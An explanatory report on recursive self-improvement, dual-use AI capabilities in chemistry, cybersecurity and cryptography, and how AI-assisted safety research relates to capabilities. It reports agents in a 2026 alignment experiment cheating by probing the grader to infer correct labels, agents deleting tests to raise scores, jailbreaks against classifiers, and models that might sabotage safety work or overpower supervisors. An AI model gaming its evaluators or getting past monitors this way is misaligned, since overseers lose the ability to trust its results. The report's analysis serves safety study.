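# Dual-use AI tools and the limits that could be placed on recursive self-improvement

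## What is recursive self-improvement?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which an AI system helps to build a more capable system, which is then better at building the next one. In full RSI, AI designs, trains and tests its successors without people directing the process. The idea dates from the 1960s and for decades interested mainly philosophers and forecasters. AI models now write much of the software used to build new ones, and the term has become common in the industry.

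Writers use the term "recursive self-improvement" (RSI) in different ways. *Definitions of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, 2026) collects the wording of 28 publications on RSI and related ideas, from 1965 to 2026. METR (2026), a research organisation that assesses the risks of the most capable AI models, finds agreement that the term refers to feedback in which what models can do affects how models get better. Some writers apply it to any such feedback. Others require feedback strong enough to make growth faster than exponential, or a fully autonomous process. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, distinguishes a "prosaic" version, in which AI companies' productivity gains compound, from a "maximalist" one, in which an AI system designs its own successor.

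### The parts of an AI agent

A model is a computer program that takes in text, and often images, and produces text in reply. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers it learns in training. During training, a computer runs the model on many examples, scores the outputs and adjusts the weights slightly so that later outputs score better. After training, the weights normally stay the same, even as people use the model.

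Suppose a company sells accounting software, and a customer reports that the export button has stopped working. An employee could paste the report into a chatbot, and the model would suggest a repair without opening the company's files or running anything. An agent is a model run in a loop, where it repeatedly observes and acts through tools until it stops. Given the same report, a coding agent would search the software's code for the export function, change a few lines, run the program, read any error message and try again.

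The harness, or scaffolding, is everything around the model that makes it an agent: instructions, tools, memory, control code and stopping rules. Here it might include the tool that opens files, the notes the agent keeps between attempts, and a rule that ends the work after twenty attempts.

A repair also needs an evaluator, which is whatever scores a proposed change, such as a test suite, a proof checker, another model or a person. The accounting company has a test suite, a set of small programs that run the software and check whether each function gives the right result. SWE-bench, a standard test of coding ability, works the same way. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, the model receives a real codebase and a real bug report, and must write a change that passes the project's own tests.

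*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 research papers, defines self-improvement as a process in which a system takes part in producing a better version of itself or of its outputs, and some evaluator determines what counts as better. A change can therefore count as an improvement even if it causes a fault that the evaluator doesn't check for. For example, a repair that crashes when exporting an empty ledger will pass if the company's tests never export one.

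### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

The statistician I. J. Good set out the classic argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). His core passage is three sentences long, and Chalmers (2010) supplied the reasoning between them in *The Singularity*. The full argument runs as follows.

1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. This assumes that intelligence is a property that one can compare between systems. The argument also needs someone to build the first such machine.
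2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities. For the argument to work, design must depend mainly on intellect, so that a shortage of chips, electricity or experimental results does not hold back a cleverer designer.
3. The machine can therefore design a better machine than people can. If people designed the first machine, it can design one better than itself. This assumes that a better machine is possible.
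4. The second machine can do the same, and so can the third. Here the argument assumes that each gain in intelligence brings a comparable gain in the ability to design intelligent systems, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis.
5. Each machine does what it is capable of, and an "intelligence explosion" follows. This assumes the absence of what Chalmers calls defeaters: disasters, disinclination or active prevention.

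The argument depends most on the fourth step, as simple arithmetic shows. If every machine is 10% more capable than its predecessor, capability rises more than tenfold in 25 generations. If the first gain is 10% and each later gain is half the one before, the total gain never reaches 22%. Every machine improves on the last in both cases, but only the first case resembles an explosion. Thorstad (2022) criticizes the argument at this step in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, saying that it relies on scientifically implausible assumptions about growth.

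The fifth step matters for any attempt to set limits because active prevention counts as a defeater. A person can therefore accept Good's whole argument and still think that people could stop or slow the process. Good also claimed that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Gizmodo quotes this condition, but many retellings omit it. Good did not explain how later machines would work, asking, "who am I to guess what principles they will devise?"

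### Four activities that share the name

Current research uses "self-improvement" for at least four activities, which differ in what changes and in how long the change lasts.

The simplest form of self-improvement is revising an answer. The coding agent drafts a repair, criticises the draft and writes another. Two methods from 2023, Self-Refine and Reflexion, established this loop. Neither the weights nor the harness changes, and the improvement does not carry over to later tasks. It also depends on outside evidence. Chen and colleagues cite an influential result by Huang and colleagues that language models largely cannot correct their own reasoning without external feedback, and that trying can make the answer worse. The agent gets such feedback if it reruns the tests, but not if it only rereads its repair.

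An agent can also revise its harness. After a failed attempt, it might add a note to its instructions saying that the tests need a running database, or write a new search tool. The model's weights stay the same, but the next task starts from the revised harness, so changes accumulate. The Darwin Gödel Machine, an agent that rewrites its own code, is an example.

Training a model on data it generated changes the model itself. For example, a coding agent attempts thousands of repairs, and the developer trains the model on the ones that pass a test suite. STaR, an early method of this kind, filtered a model's own written reasoning and trained the model on it. The improvement persists in the weights, but a poor test suite will let bad repairs into the training data.

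An AI agent doing AI research works on the software that trains models. It proposes a change to the training method, runs an experiment and interprets the result. FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, two systems that search for new algorithms, have made discoveries that feed back into the infrastructure of AI development.

These activities are recursive to very different degrees. An agent that repairs an export button gets no better at making repairs. A new search tool may help it with the next repair and perhaps with the next revision of the harness. A better training method comes closest to what Good described, because it can improve every later model, including those that look for the next training method.

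### What improves, and who checks the improvement

Chen and colleagues replace the loose vocabulary with two axes, the first of which is what the system improves. Their categories differ slightly from the four activities above. They group answers and harnesses together, since both change while the system is in use, and they give the evaluator its own category.

| What improves | Example with the coding agent | Papers |
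|---|---|---|
| Behaviour in use | The agent revises a repair or its own harness | 393 |
| The model, through a training phase | The model trains on repairs that passed the tests | 340 |
| The evaluator | The agent writes stricter tests, or helps to build a model that scores repairs | 318 |
| The research process | The agent devises and tests new training methods | 139 |

The remaining 60 papers deal with theory, limits and safety.

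The second axis is who validates the improvement. With a human *in* the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human *on* the loop, an automatic signal such as a test result scores the changes, while people audit the outcomes and decide what to deploy. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

Nearly all of the 1,250 papers fall in the middle position, with a human on the loop, though a single person carried out and corrected the classification. The survey samples only public papers, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can observe industrial practice only through what companies publish. It therefore provides little evidence about what happens inside AI companies, where closed loops could be more common than in the literature.

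### Fixed and changeable standards

The survey mainly distinguishes between bounded self-refinement and open-ended recursive self-improvement. In bounded self-refinement, improvement is measured against a fixed evaluator that the system cannot change. In the open-ended case, the system changes both itself and the criteria or machinery of improvement, so no fixed standard remains outside it.

Suppose the coding agent is allowed to edit the accounting software but not the tests. The hundredth version of the software faces the same tests as the first, so anyone can compare their scores. Now suppose the agent can edit the tests too. It could delete the failing test for the export button, which would raise the score without fixing the button. It could also add the missing test for empty ledgers, which might lower the score but would improve the test suite. The score alone doesn't show whether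 the tests got better or worse. To judge that, someone needs a separate standard that the agent has not changed. A blanket ban on changing evaluators would block the cheating, but it would also block useful changes such as adding the missing test.

On current evidence, Chen and colleagues judge that open-ended systems are still limited by their need for outside evidence, by the cost of computing, and by collapse, in which systems that learn from their own output degrade. Whether a system is bounded or open-ended is also separate from how autonomous it is. An agent that worked for months without human review against a locked test suite would be a closed loop but still bounded. Chen and colleagues see the greatest safety concern where autonomy and open-endedness combine, in closed loops that also modify their own evaluators.

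### Where present practice stands

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes its own development in five stages. From 2021 to 2023, people wrote the code by hand. From 2023, they used chatbots to produce short snippets, which they copied into their own files. From 2025, coding agents wrote and edited code directly, sometimes whole files. In the fourth stage, which Anthropic labels "today", agents run code themselves and delegate hours of work to other agents. In the fifth stage, "closing the loop", which is still in the future, agents would build and train models themselves.

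By May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged into its codebase, but full recursive self-improvement had not arrived. Anthropic explains the gap by comparing the tasks it gives staff as they gain experience. A new employee is told to fix a broken export button. A more experienced one has to find out why the network slows down under heavy load and choose how to investigate. The most senior staff decide what the team should build next quarter. Claude can now do much of the first two kinds of work. People are still better at choosing problems, deciding which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

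This spectrum is a company's account of its own products, and Chen and colleagues use it to frame their survey, not as evidence. It also leaves out whether people set the problem and the scoring criteria, which the survey's division captures. In a safety-research project that Anthropic published in April 2026, Claude-powered agents designed every experiment, which puts the work close to the spectrum's fifth stage. But people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rubric, so under the survey's division the project was still bounded self-refinement.

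### The objection to the word "self"

Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, asks what the "self" in "recursive self-improvement" is. The answer depends on where one draws the boundary of the system. Self-improvement requires something to generate the signal that marks one output as better than another, and something to change that signal. Salvaggio argues that a model cannot currently generate signals of the same quality across the different layers of its own architecture. Recent gains in coding and mathematics came from training on tasks with automatically checkable answers, and Salvaggio sees no reason to infer equal progress in the other abilities that self-improvement would need.

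Salvaggio compares a fully enclosed loop to a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. Agents that are copies of one model share the same training, and without varied input their work converges. As evidence, Salvaggio cites an experiment from the summer of 2026 in which agents received research questions from human-written papers that were not yet published. The agents handled the engineering, but they did not take feedback or change course when an approach was plainly failing. These results may not hold for later agents.

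Pickering (2026) argues in *The Myth of Recursive AI Self-Improvement* that AI systems write code, generate data and help with evaluation, but people select the objectives, and the training loop and data filtering remain outside the model. Pickering calls this AI-assisted development. If the two critics are right, the process improves a company, made up of staff, models, computers and test suites, and "self" is misleading because the company runs the process.

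The word "self" fits poorly in another way too. An online discussion, *What do people mean by “recursive self-improvement”?*, separates a "hard" form, in which one system changes its architecture and keeps its memories and goals, from an "easy" form, in which one model trains another from scratch. Early writing on the subject described something like the hard form. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, quotes a 2008 post by Eliezer Yudkowsky, who popularised the term, about giving an AI the problem "redesign your own cognitive algorithms". Current practice is closer to the easy form, in which no single self persists from one model to the next.

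Most of the concept survives these objections, because Good's argument is about machines that design better machines and does not require a machine to improve itself. It applies equally if a company designs the better machines with help from its existing models. The feedback that METR identifies as common to all the definitions would still exist. METR's researchers avoid "RSI" as a technical term and ask instead whether the feedback is strong enough for "self-sustaining acceleration". Anthropic argues that progress could compound even if Claude never learned to choose good research problems, since each researcher would be directing far more work than before.

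The objection does remove the assumption that the process runs by itself. As long as people choose the objectives, pay for the computing and decide which results count, a company or a government could apply a limit at each of those decisions.

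## Why can powerful AI tools both help and harm?

A tool or finding is dual use if it can serve both beneficial and harmful purposes. The coding agent that repairs the accounting company's export button can also search the same code for a security flaw. The agent does the same work whether the company uses the result to fix the flaw or a thief uses it to copy customers' accounts.

The idea of dual use is much older than AI and comes from chemistry, biology and arms control. Brackmann, Gemünden and colleagues (2022), in *Assessing emerging technologies from an arms control perspective*, give the example of nitroglycerine, which lowers blood pressure and is also an explosive. Fertiliser production still depends on Fritz Haber's method of making ammonia, and Haber later helped to turn chlorine into a weapon in the First World War.

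Dual use also explains the wording of the Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972. States promise never to develop or keep biological agents in types and quantities "that have no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". A laboratory may therefore grow a dangerous bacterium to make a vaccine, and an inspector could not tell from the bacterium alone whether the work was lawful. The convention has no system for verifying that states comply.

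### The argument applied to AI

The argument starts from the claim that the same general skills can be used to help or to harm. To find a security flaw, a model has to read code, guess how it could fail and test the guess, and repairing a program takes the same abilities. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) attributes the hacking skill of Claude Mythos Preview, a model from April 2026, to its general strength in coding and reasoning.

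Narrow skills may be easier to weaken. Campbell, Herington and White (2026), in *Censoring chemical data to mitigate dual use risk*, studied models that predict the properties of molecules. Leaving sensitive molecules out of the training data did not work, because the models could extrapolate to them from the remaining data. Adding random errors to the sensitive data made predictions about such molecules worse. It is unclear whether this method would work on a general model trained on most of the internet.

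The purpose of a request is also often unclear from its wording. For example, the owner of a login page, a consultant and an attacker could all use the same words to ask a model whether the page has a flaw that would let a stranger in. Anthropic makes this point about advanced work in security and biology. Users can explain why they are asking, but a dishonest user can invent a reason.

Some harms are also large and hard to undo. Someone who gets bad tax advice can correct the return, but nobody can make stolen medical records private again once they are published. When Anthropic gave more organisations access to Mythos Preview in June 2026, it estimated that for most of them, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people.

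Wider access raises both the benefit and the risk. Suppose one user in 10,000 wants to do damage. If a company expands access to its model from 10,000 people to ten million, the number of attackers it equips rises from one to 1,000, and the number of people doing useful work grows by the same factor. Whether wide access does more harm than good depends on how much damage one attacker can do and how well everyone else can use the same tools to prevent it.

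### The drug-discovery study of 2022

Fabio Urbina and colleagues showed that a small change can make a useful program harmful. Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that uses machine learning to look for drugs, was invited to speak at a Swiss arms-control conference about how its technology could be misused. Its chief executive recalls in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the team had never considered the question.

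The company's program proposed new molecules and scored them, rewarding predicted effect against a disease and penalizing predicted toxicity. For the talk, the team changed the toxicity penalty into a reward but kept the same search method. In less than six hours, the program produced 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold, including known chemical-warfare agents and new molecules with higher predicted toxicity. "It wasn't any different from something we had done before," Urbina says in Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*.

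Nobody made or tested any of the molecules. The 2026 review *Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology* concludes that the study showed how easily someone could redirect such a program but left open whether the molecules were toxic. Brackmann and colleagues, one of whom co-wrote the study, add that new designs are a harder route for an attacker than agents that chemists already know how to make. They also note that any new agent would still count as a chemical weapon under the treaties. A design is still far from a weapon, and the program did nothing to shorten the remaining steps.

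### Anthropic's restriction of Mythos

In computer security, a model's output is much closer to a working attack, because the attack is itself software. A model can write an exploit, which is code that takes advantage of a flaw, and run it to see whether it works.

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that it would not make its AI model Mythos Preview generally available. In a few weeks of testing, the model had found thousands of flaws that the software's developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One had existed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and let an attacker crash a machine just by connecting to it. Another was in a line of code in video software that automated tests had run five million times without catching it. These are a company's claims about its own product, but the software's maintainers have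 since patched both flaws.

Anthropic gave the model to a group of large technology companies and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It reasoned that safeguards were not yet good enough for a public release, and that other developers would soon have similar models, so defenders needed a head start. By June the company was expanding the programme to about 200 organisations. Partners had already found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws, according to *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners* (Tolomia, 2026).

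The head start lasted nine weeks, until June, when Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to selected defenders. Both are the same underlying model, but Mythos 5 has some of the safeguards removed. The US government then placed export controls on both, citing security concerns, and relaxed them about two weeks later (Fortune, 2026). The pairing is good evidence that useful and dangerous skills are hard to separate, because Anthropic put filters around the model it had instead of building a public model without the hacking skill.

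### The weaknesses in cryptography

Cryptography is the mathematics that keeps online data private and proves who sent a message. A scheme is secure only while nobody knows a quick way to solve the mathematical problem behind it, so a model that is good at mathematics may also be good at breaking codes. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described two attacks that its researchers had found with Mythos Preview. One significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed scheme for digital signatures. The other worked on a reduced version of AES, a widely used cipher, and neither attack affected systems in use.

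In December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly disclosed that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography currently used to protect the internet, while testing unreleased models. They wrote that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public. The weaknesses also do not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which are newer schemes designed to withstand quantum computers.

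The two companies told the government about the findings, restricted access to them and withheld their methods. They are also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks, and intend to move their own systems to the newer standards by mid-2027, years earlier than planned.

Outsiders cannot judge how serious the weaknesses are while the methods stay secret. But if two companies found weaknesses separately, a third probably could too. A weakness in the mathematics also takes longer to fix than a software flaw, which the program's maker can correct with one patch. Every owner of a system that relies on the mathematics has to switch to another scheme.

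Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for work on the foundations of cryptography, supports careful disclosure but opposes slowing the research. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that people can trust a scheme only after experts have tried hard to break it, so a stronger attacker provides a better test. She also warns that mathematical discoveries may not stay within one country or a few laboratories, so adversaries may find the same weaknesses if legitimate researchers slow down. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, though her argument does not depend on it.

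The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), adds that this is a good time to discover which new forms of cryptography are weak, because organisations are already replacing their older ones. He makes an exception for the case where AI defeats all the hard problems that cryptography relies on.

Goldwasser's argument is strong where a weakness exists whether or not anyone looks for it and a replacement is ready. It applies less well to chemical weapons, because the human body's vulnerability to them can't be fixed. The argument also implies that secrecy is useful only for a short time. If other laboratories will make the same discoveries, withholding the methods mainly gives people time to switch to the replacement.

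### Whether defenders gain more than attackers

If AI helps defenders more than attackers, wider access could reduce the total risk. Defenders do have advantages, since a company can scan its own code before releasing it, and one patch fixes the flaw for every customer who installs it. CyberScoop, a security news site, reported that customers of a product built on one of Anthropic's public models had patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

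However, a repair doesn't protect people until they install it. The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Pipeline Generates 948 Linux Root Escalation Exploits in 30-Hour Run* (2026) reports that OpenAI's system reproduced 1,724 known flaws in Linux, the operating system on most servers, and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. The work cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per exploit. An attacker with similar tools could exploit a published flaw before many owners had fixed it.

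Patching is also falling behind. *Bugmageddon?* (Hendrix and Faler, 2026) reports that publicly disclosed flaws passed 100,000 for the year in November 2026, more than double the 2025 total. Bank of America brought in 1,000 contractors to fix the flaws that Mythos had found. Outages at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the US aviation regulator suggested that rushed patches were breaking things. The count overstates the danger in one respect, because it measures discovery, and defenders can only fix flaws that someone has found.

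The balance therefore depends heavily on how fast each organisation can patch. Large software companies are probably better placed to patch quickly than hospitals and water plants. Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reported that an August 2026 open letter from more than 100 companies named both, and warned that organisations had only months to prepare. Defence may still win in the long run, because each old flaw needs fixing only once and AI can help people write software with fewer new flaws.

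### Vetted access

AI companies try to make their tools do more good relative to harm by giving the strongest ones to people they have checked. For example, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) has three tiers.

| Tier | Permitted work | Who can join |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Individuals and organisations |
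| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks that test an organisation's defences | Organisations, up to 75 users each |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems such as power grids | Organisations, up to 25 users each, after a review with the US government |

Anthropic checks each applicant's identity, asks about their security work and normally keeps records of use to look for abuse. It prohibits extortion, denial-of-service attacks and physical damage in every tier. OpenAI took a similar approach with its Astra model by giving trusted testers first access to its strongest hacking abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026).

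Vetting helps because a person's job can reveal more about their purpose than the wording of a request. But it cannot rule out dishonest employees or stolen accounts, and it gives a few companies a lot of power. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes organisations that spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access. Anthropic has since opened its lowest tier to individuals, including volunteers who maintain free software, and aims to decide on their applications within two days. The company can still withdraw access at its sole discretion.

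Vetting also restricts only the models of companies that practise it, and Anthropic expects cheap models with powerful hacking skills to arrive soon. Restricting access therefore mostly gives defenders more time, and its value depends on how much they fix before those models arrive.

### Safeguards that refuse some uses

Developers rely on safeguards to block or divert risky requests from the general public. Anthropic gave Fable 5 classifiers, which are separate AI systems that look for misuse. If a classifier flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model answered it. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a universal jailbreak, a technique that reliably gets past the safeguards. The UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Anthropic thinks it is probably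 impossible to prevent such techniques completely, and aims to make them slow and expensive.

Safeguards against misuse also hinder honest users. At first, Fable 5 passed most biology and chemistry requests to the weaker model, including those from researchers looking for treatments. Anthropic later revised the biology safeguards to reduce these false alarms. Better classifiers can remove many mistakes, but a filter that checks only the text of a request can't distinguish an honest user from a malicious one who types the same thing. Identity checks and refusals therefore work best together.

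### Risk without a harmful user

Vetting, refusals and a head start for defenders all address misuse, which requires a harmful user to make a dangerous chemical, run an exploit or read a stolen message. But a tool that speeds up AI development can create risk even when everyone uses it as intended.

Suppose well-meaning researchers at an AI company use a coding agent to find a better training method. The next model may be far better at finding flaws in other people's software, or may behave in ways its developers cannot control, and it may exist before anyone has built safeguards for it. Identity checks and classifiers that detect malicious requests would not prevent this, because the researchers have permission and their requests are not malicious. Research aimed only at safety could pose the same risk, since it can also make models more capable.

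*Policy on the AI Exponential*, by Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, proposes that outside experts test powerful models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research and development that could accelerate the other three. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) goes further and calls for legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such limits would have to apply to the research itself, no matter who does it or how good their reasons are.

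## Can AI be used for safety research without also speeding up capabilities?

A limit on AI research could backfire if it also delayed the work that makes AI safe. Safety research aims to make models behave as intended and to prevent their misuse, while capabilities research aims to enable them to do more. The same company often does both, using the same agents and computers, and results from one can help the other.

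### Protective technology first

In 2002 the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed differential technological development, the idea that society should speed up protective technologies and slow down dangerous ones. For example, a government could fund vaccines and disease monitoring before research that makes viruses more contagious. The order matters even if both technologies arrive eventually, because a vaccine developed after a more contagious virus is too late for the first outbreak.

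Joe Carlsmith's *AI for AI safety* (2025) applies similar reasoning to the work that AI models do. It describes two feedback loops. The capabilities loop is recursive self-improvement. In the safety loop, people use models they can already trust to develop safety methods, measure risks and hold back development when necessary. This lets them safely use a more capable model, which can do more safety work.

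Carlsmith argues that the safety loop has to outpace the capabilities loop or restrain it. Suppose a company's best model scores 100 on a capability scale, and the company could safely handle one that scores 120. If capability grows by 10% a month and the safe level by 5%, the model passes the safe level in the fourth month. If the company slows capability growth to 5%, the model stays below it. A single scale is a simplification. Each developer also has its own capability and safe level, as a commenter on Carlsmith's essay points out, so one company's safety margin does not protect anyone from another company's model.

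### What the safety loop needs

Several conditions must hold for AI-driven safety research to keep pace with AI-driven capabilities research. Models have to become good at safety research about as early as they become good at capabilities research. People have to be able to tell good safety work from bad, or they can't get good work out of a capable model. The models must not sabotage safety work while doing other work properly, and they have to become useful before they can overpower their supervisors. Companies also need enough time and have to devote enough of their computing to safety.

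Carlsmith uses the term "sweet spot" for the range in which models are very useful but cannot yet take control, and isn't sure that it exists or would last long. If it does exist, it is a good place to slow down, because people can spend the extra time on AI-assisted safety work. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) also argues that the timing of a slowdown matters. Amodei thinks a slowdown in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous one might behave. Today's models do show this, and Amodei believes that even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

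Slowing AI development also slows safety research that relies on AI, because safety researchers have to wait for better models too. Carlsmith concedes that people have good reason to doubt a company that races ahead while promising to slow down at the last moment.

### Learning from human feedback

The two loops are easier to manage if safety and capabilities research are separate. Learning from human feedback is a prominent case where they overlapped.

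*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to give AI systems goals that are hard to write as a formula. People watched pairs of short clips of a system's behaviour and picked the better one. The researchers trained a second model to predict those choices, then trained the system to get high scores from it. The method worked for Atari games and simulated robots, with feedback on less than 1% of what the system did. About an hour of a person's time was enough to teach a complex new behaviour.

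OpenAI later used the method on language models. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way, with 1.3 billion weights, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion. When OpenAI gave a full-sized GPT-3 the same training, people preferred it to the original 85% of the time. ChatGPT, released in November 2022, was also trained with human feedback. The bank UBS estimated that it had 100 million monthly users in January 2023.

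Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, defended it in *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023). He argued that training on good examples worked nearly as well, that other people would have developed the method anyway, and that safety research accounts for only a small part of capabilities progress. A commenter on the post credited most of ChatGPT's success to learning from human feedback, and estimated that ChatGPT had brought about $10 billion of extra investment into AI. Christiano accepted that this was possible if total investment was $200 billion to $500 billion. He guessed that without ChatGPT's release, human-level AI would arrive one to four weeks later.

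Both figures are guesses, because nobody can observe a world without ChatGPT. They also cover only one product and leave out the method's effect on later models. But safety and commercial value clearly overlap here, because a model that does what people ask is easier to control and to sell.

### Other kinds of safety research

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside a model, for example to find out whether it is hiding something. In most cases this work probably helps capabilities only indirectly, by showing developers why a model fails, but it can also help directly. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, describes an agent that used a model's internal states to decide which training examples to trust. Training on those examples made the model more accurate.

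Evaluation design may help capabilities more, because every self-improvement loop needs an evaluator. The survey of 1,250 papers by Chen and colleagues found that models improve by training on their own output where answers are checkable, as in code and mathematics, and get worse where they are not. A reliable new test of research skill could therefore help a company train for that skill, even if the test's designer only wanted to measure a risk. Anthropic's recommended directions for safety research include tests of novel research and of long independent tasks. A test for deception is less concerning, because training a model to pass it should make the model more honest, not more skilled.

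Security hardening, such as protecting a model's weights from theft, does little to advance capabilities. The main exception is work on agents that find security flaws, because that skill depends on general coding ability.

Misuse classifiers add almost nothing to a model's abilities either, because they are separate from it. Their effect is mostly commercial, since a company with a classifier may be willing to release a model it would otherwise have withheld.

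### The "safetywashing" study of 2024

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for a statistical way to tell safety from capability. For each of 26 chat models, all now long out of date, they combined the results of a dozen benchmarks (standard tests of skills such as mathematics and reasoning) into a single capability score. They then checked whether the more capable models also did better on safety benchmarks. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative correlation means more capable models tended to do worse on the safety benchmark.

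| What the safety benchmark tests | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions on long texts, used in research on supervising stronger models | QuALITY | 89% |
| Recognising what is ethical | ETHICS | 82% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Treating demographic groups equally | Discrim-Eval | 33% |
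| Resisting jailbreaks written by people | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

Ren and colleagues found that scores on around half of the safety benchmarks they studied mostly tracked capability. A company could therefore raise many of its safety scores just by training a bigger model, and then advertise the result as safety progress, a practice the researchers call safetywashing.

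Small choices in a test's design greatly affected how closely its scores correlated with accuracy. For example, a well-calibrated model is right about 70% of the time when it is 70% confident. One common measure of calibration had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy, while another had only 20.1%. Ren and colleagues concluded that researchers should measure this correlation rather than rely on arguments about which topics count as safety.

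However, the study compared tests and did not examine the effects of safety research. A high correlation shows that more capable models score better on the safety test, but not that work on the safety problem makes models more capable. Even if the correlation is low, a particular method could still raise both scores. To find out, researchers have to measure a model's safety and capability before and after changing it.

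### Agents that do safety research

Two experiments from 2026 come closer to this. In both, Claude agents did alignment research, the part of safety research that aims to make models behave as intended.

Wen and colleagues studied how a weak supervisor can train a stronger model, which resembles the problem of people supervising AI systems smarter than themselves. A small model labelled training examples, often wrongly, and a larger model learned from the labels. A score of 0 meant the larger model did no better than the small one, and 1 meant it did as well as it would have with correct labels. Two researchers spent seven days tuning existing methods and reached 0.23. Nine AI agents reached 0.97 after five more days, at a cost of about $18,000.

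The success did not carry over to a larger model. The researchers tried one of the agents' best ideas on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, and the gain was half a point, which could have been chance. The researchers suspect they applied the idea poorly.

The agents also cheated in ways the researchers had not predicted. Some changed one answer at a time and worked out the correct label from the change in score. On coding problems, they ran the code to see whether it worked, so they no longer needed the weak teacher.

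This project also shows how hard it is to separate safety research from capabilities research. A method that gets good results from unreliable labels could help a company train a model to be honest, but it could equally help make the model better at chemistry or programming.

*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covered ten problems, including deception, flattery and giving in to jailbreaks. Five AI agents worked on each problem for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tried each one on a small model for about 30 minutes. Each method was tested three to five ways, and its improvement on a test was the share of the gap to a perfect score that it closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of these improvements, so a method that made no progress on one test scored zero even if it did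 well on the others. The researchers rejected any method that made the model clearly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

For all ten problems, the agents' top method also improved results on a test they had never seen. An earlier version of the paper, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, shows that the share of the gap closed by the best methods ranged from 26% for flattery to 96% for reward hacking, in which a model exploits flaws in how it is scored.

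The researchers also asked 28 experienced people for ideas on seven of the problems, and the agents' best method scored higher on all seven. The comparison gave the agents an advantage, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of about 150 attempts. Monitors caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, none of which became a reported result, but the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

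In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After about 60 hours, it had closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is Carlsmith's safety loop on a small scale, because one model helped make a stronger one safer. But the trial covered only the ten known problems, and the researchers used the same kind of audit to guide and score the work.

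These results do not show that safety research leaves capabilities unchanged. The main experiment checked only for losses in capability, so a method that made a model much more capable would have passed. The set-up is also dual use, because a company could use the same agents for capabilities research if it replaced the safety tests with coding tests.

### Why safety results can be harder to check

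*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl et al., 2026) distinguishes crisp tasks, where experts agree on what counts as a right answer, from fuzzy ones, where they may not. Much capabilities research is crisp. Researchers train a model, run a benchmark, adjust the training and repeat. Whether a powerful model would harm people if it had the chance is a much fuzzier question, because nobody can safely give it that chance to find out. Researchers have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and judge how much it proves.

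Using AI agents for safety research could make mistakes harder to spot. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of, so the mistakes that remain tend to be ones that people miss. Agents built on the same model may also miss the same things. If five tests each miss a dangerous model 10% of the time, all five will miss it only once in 100,000 cases if their errors are independent, but it could be as often as 10% of the time if they share the same flaw.

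Bowkis and colleagues fear that agents could produce a convincing but wrong safety assessment even if no model is trying to deceive anyone. In most sciences, later experiments expose such errors, but a company might release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

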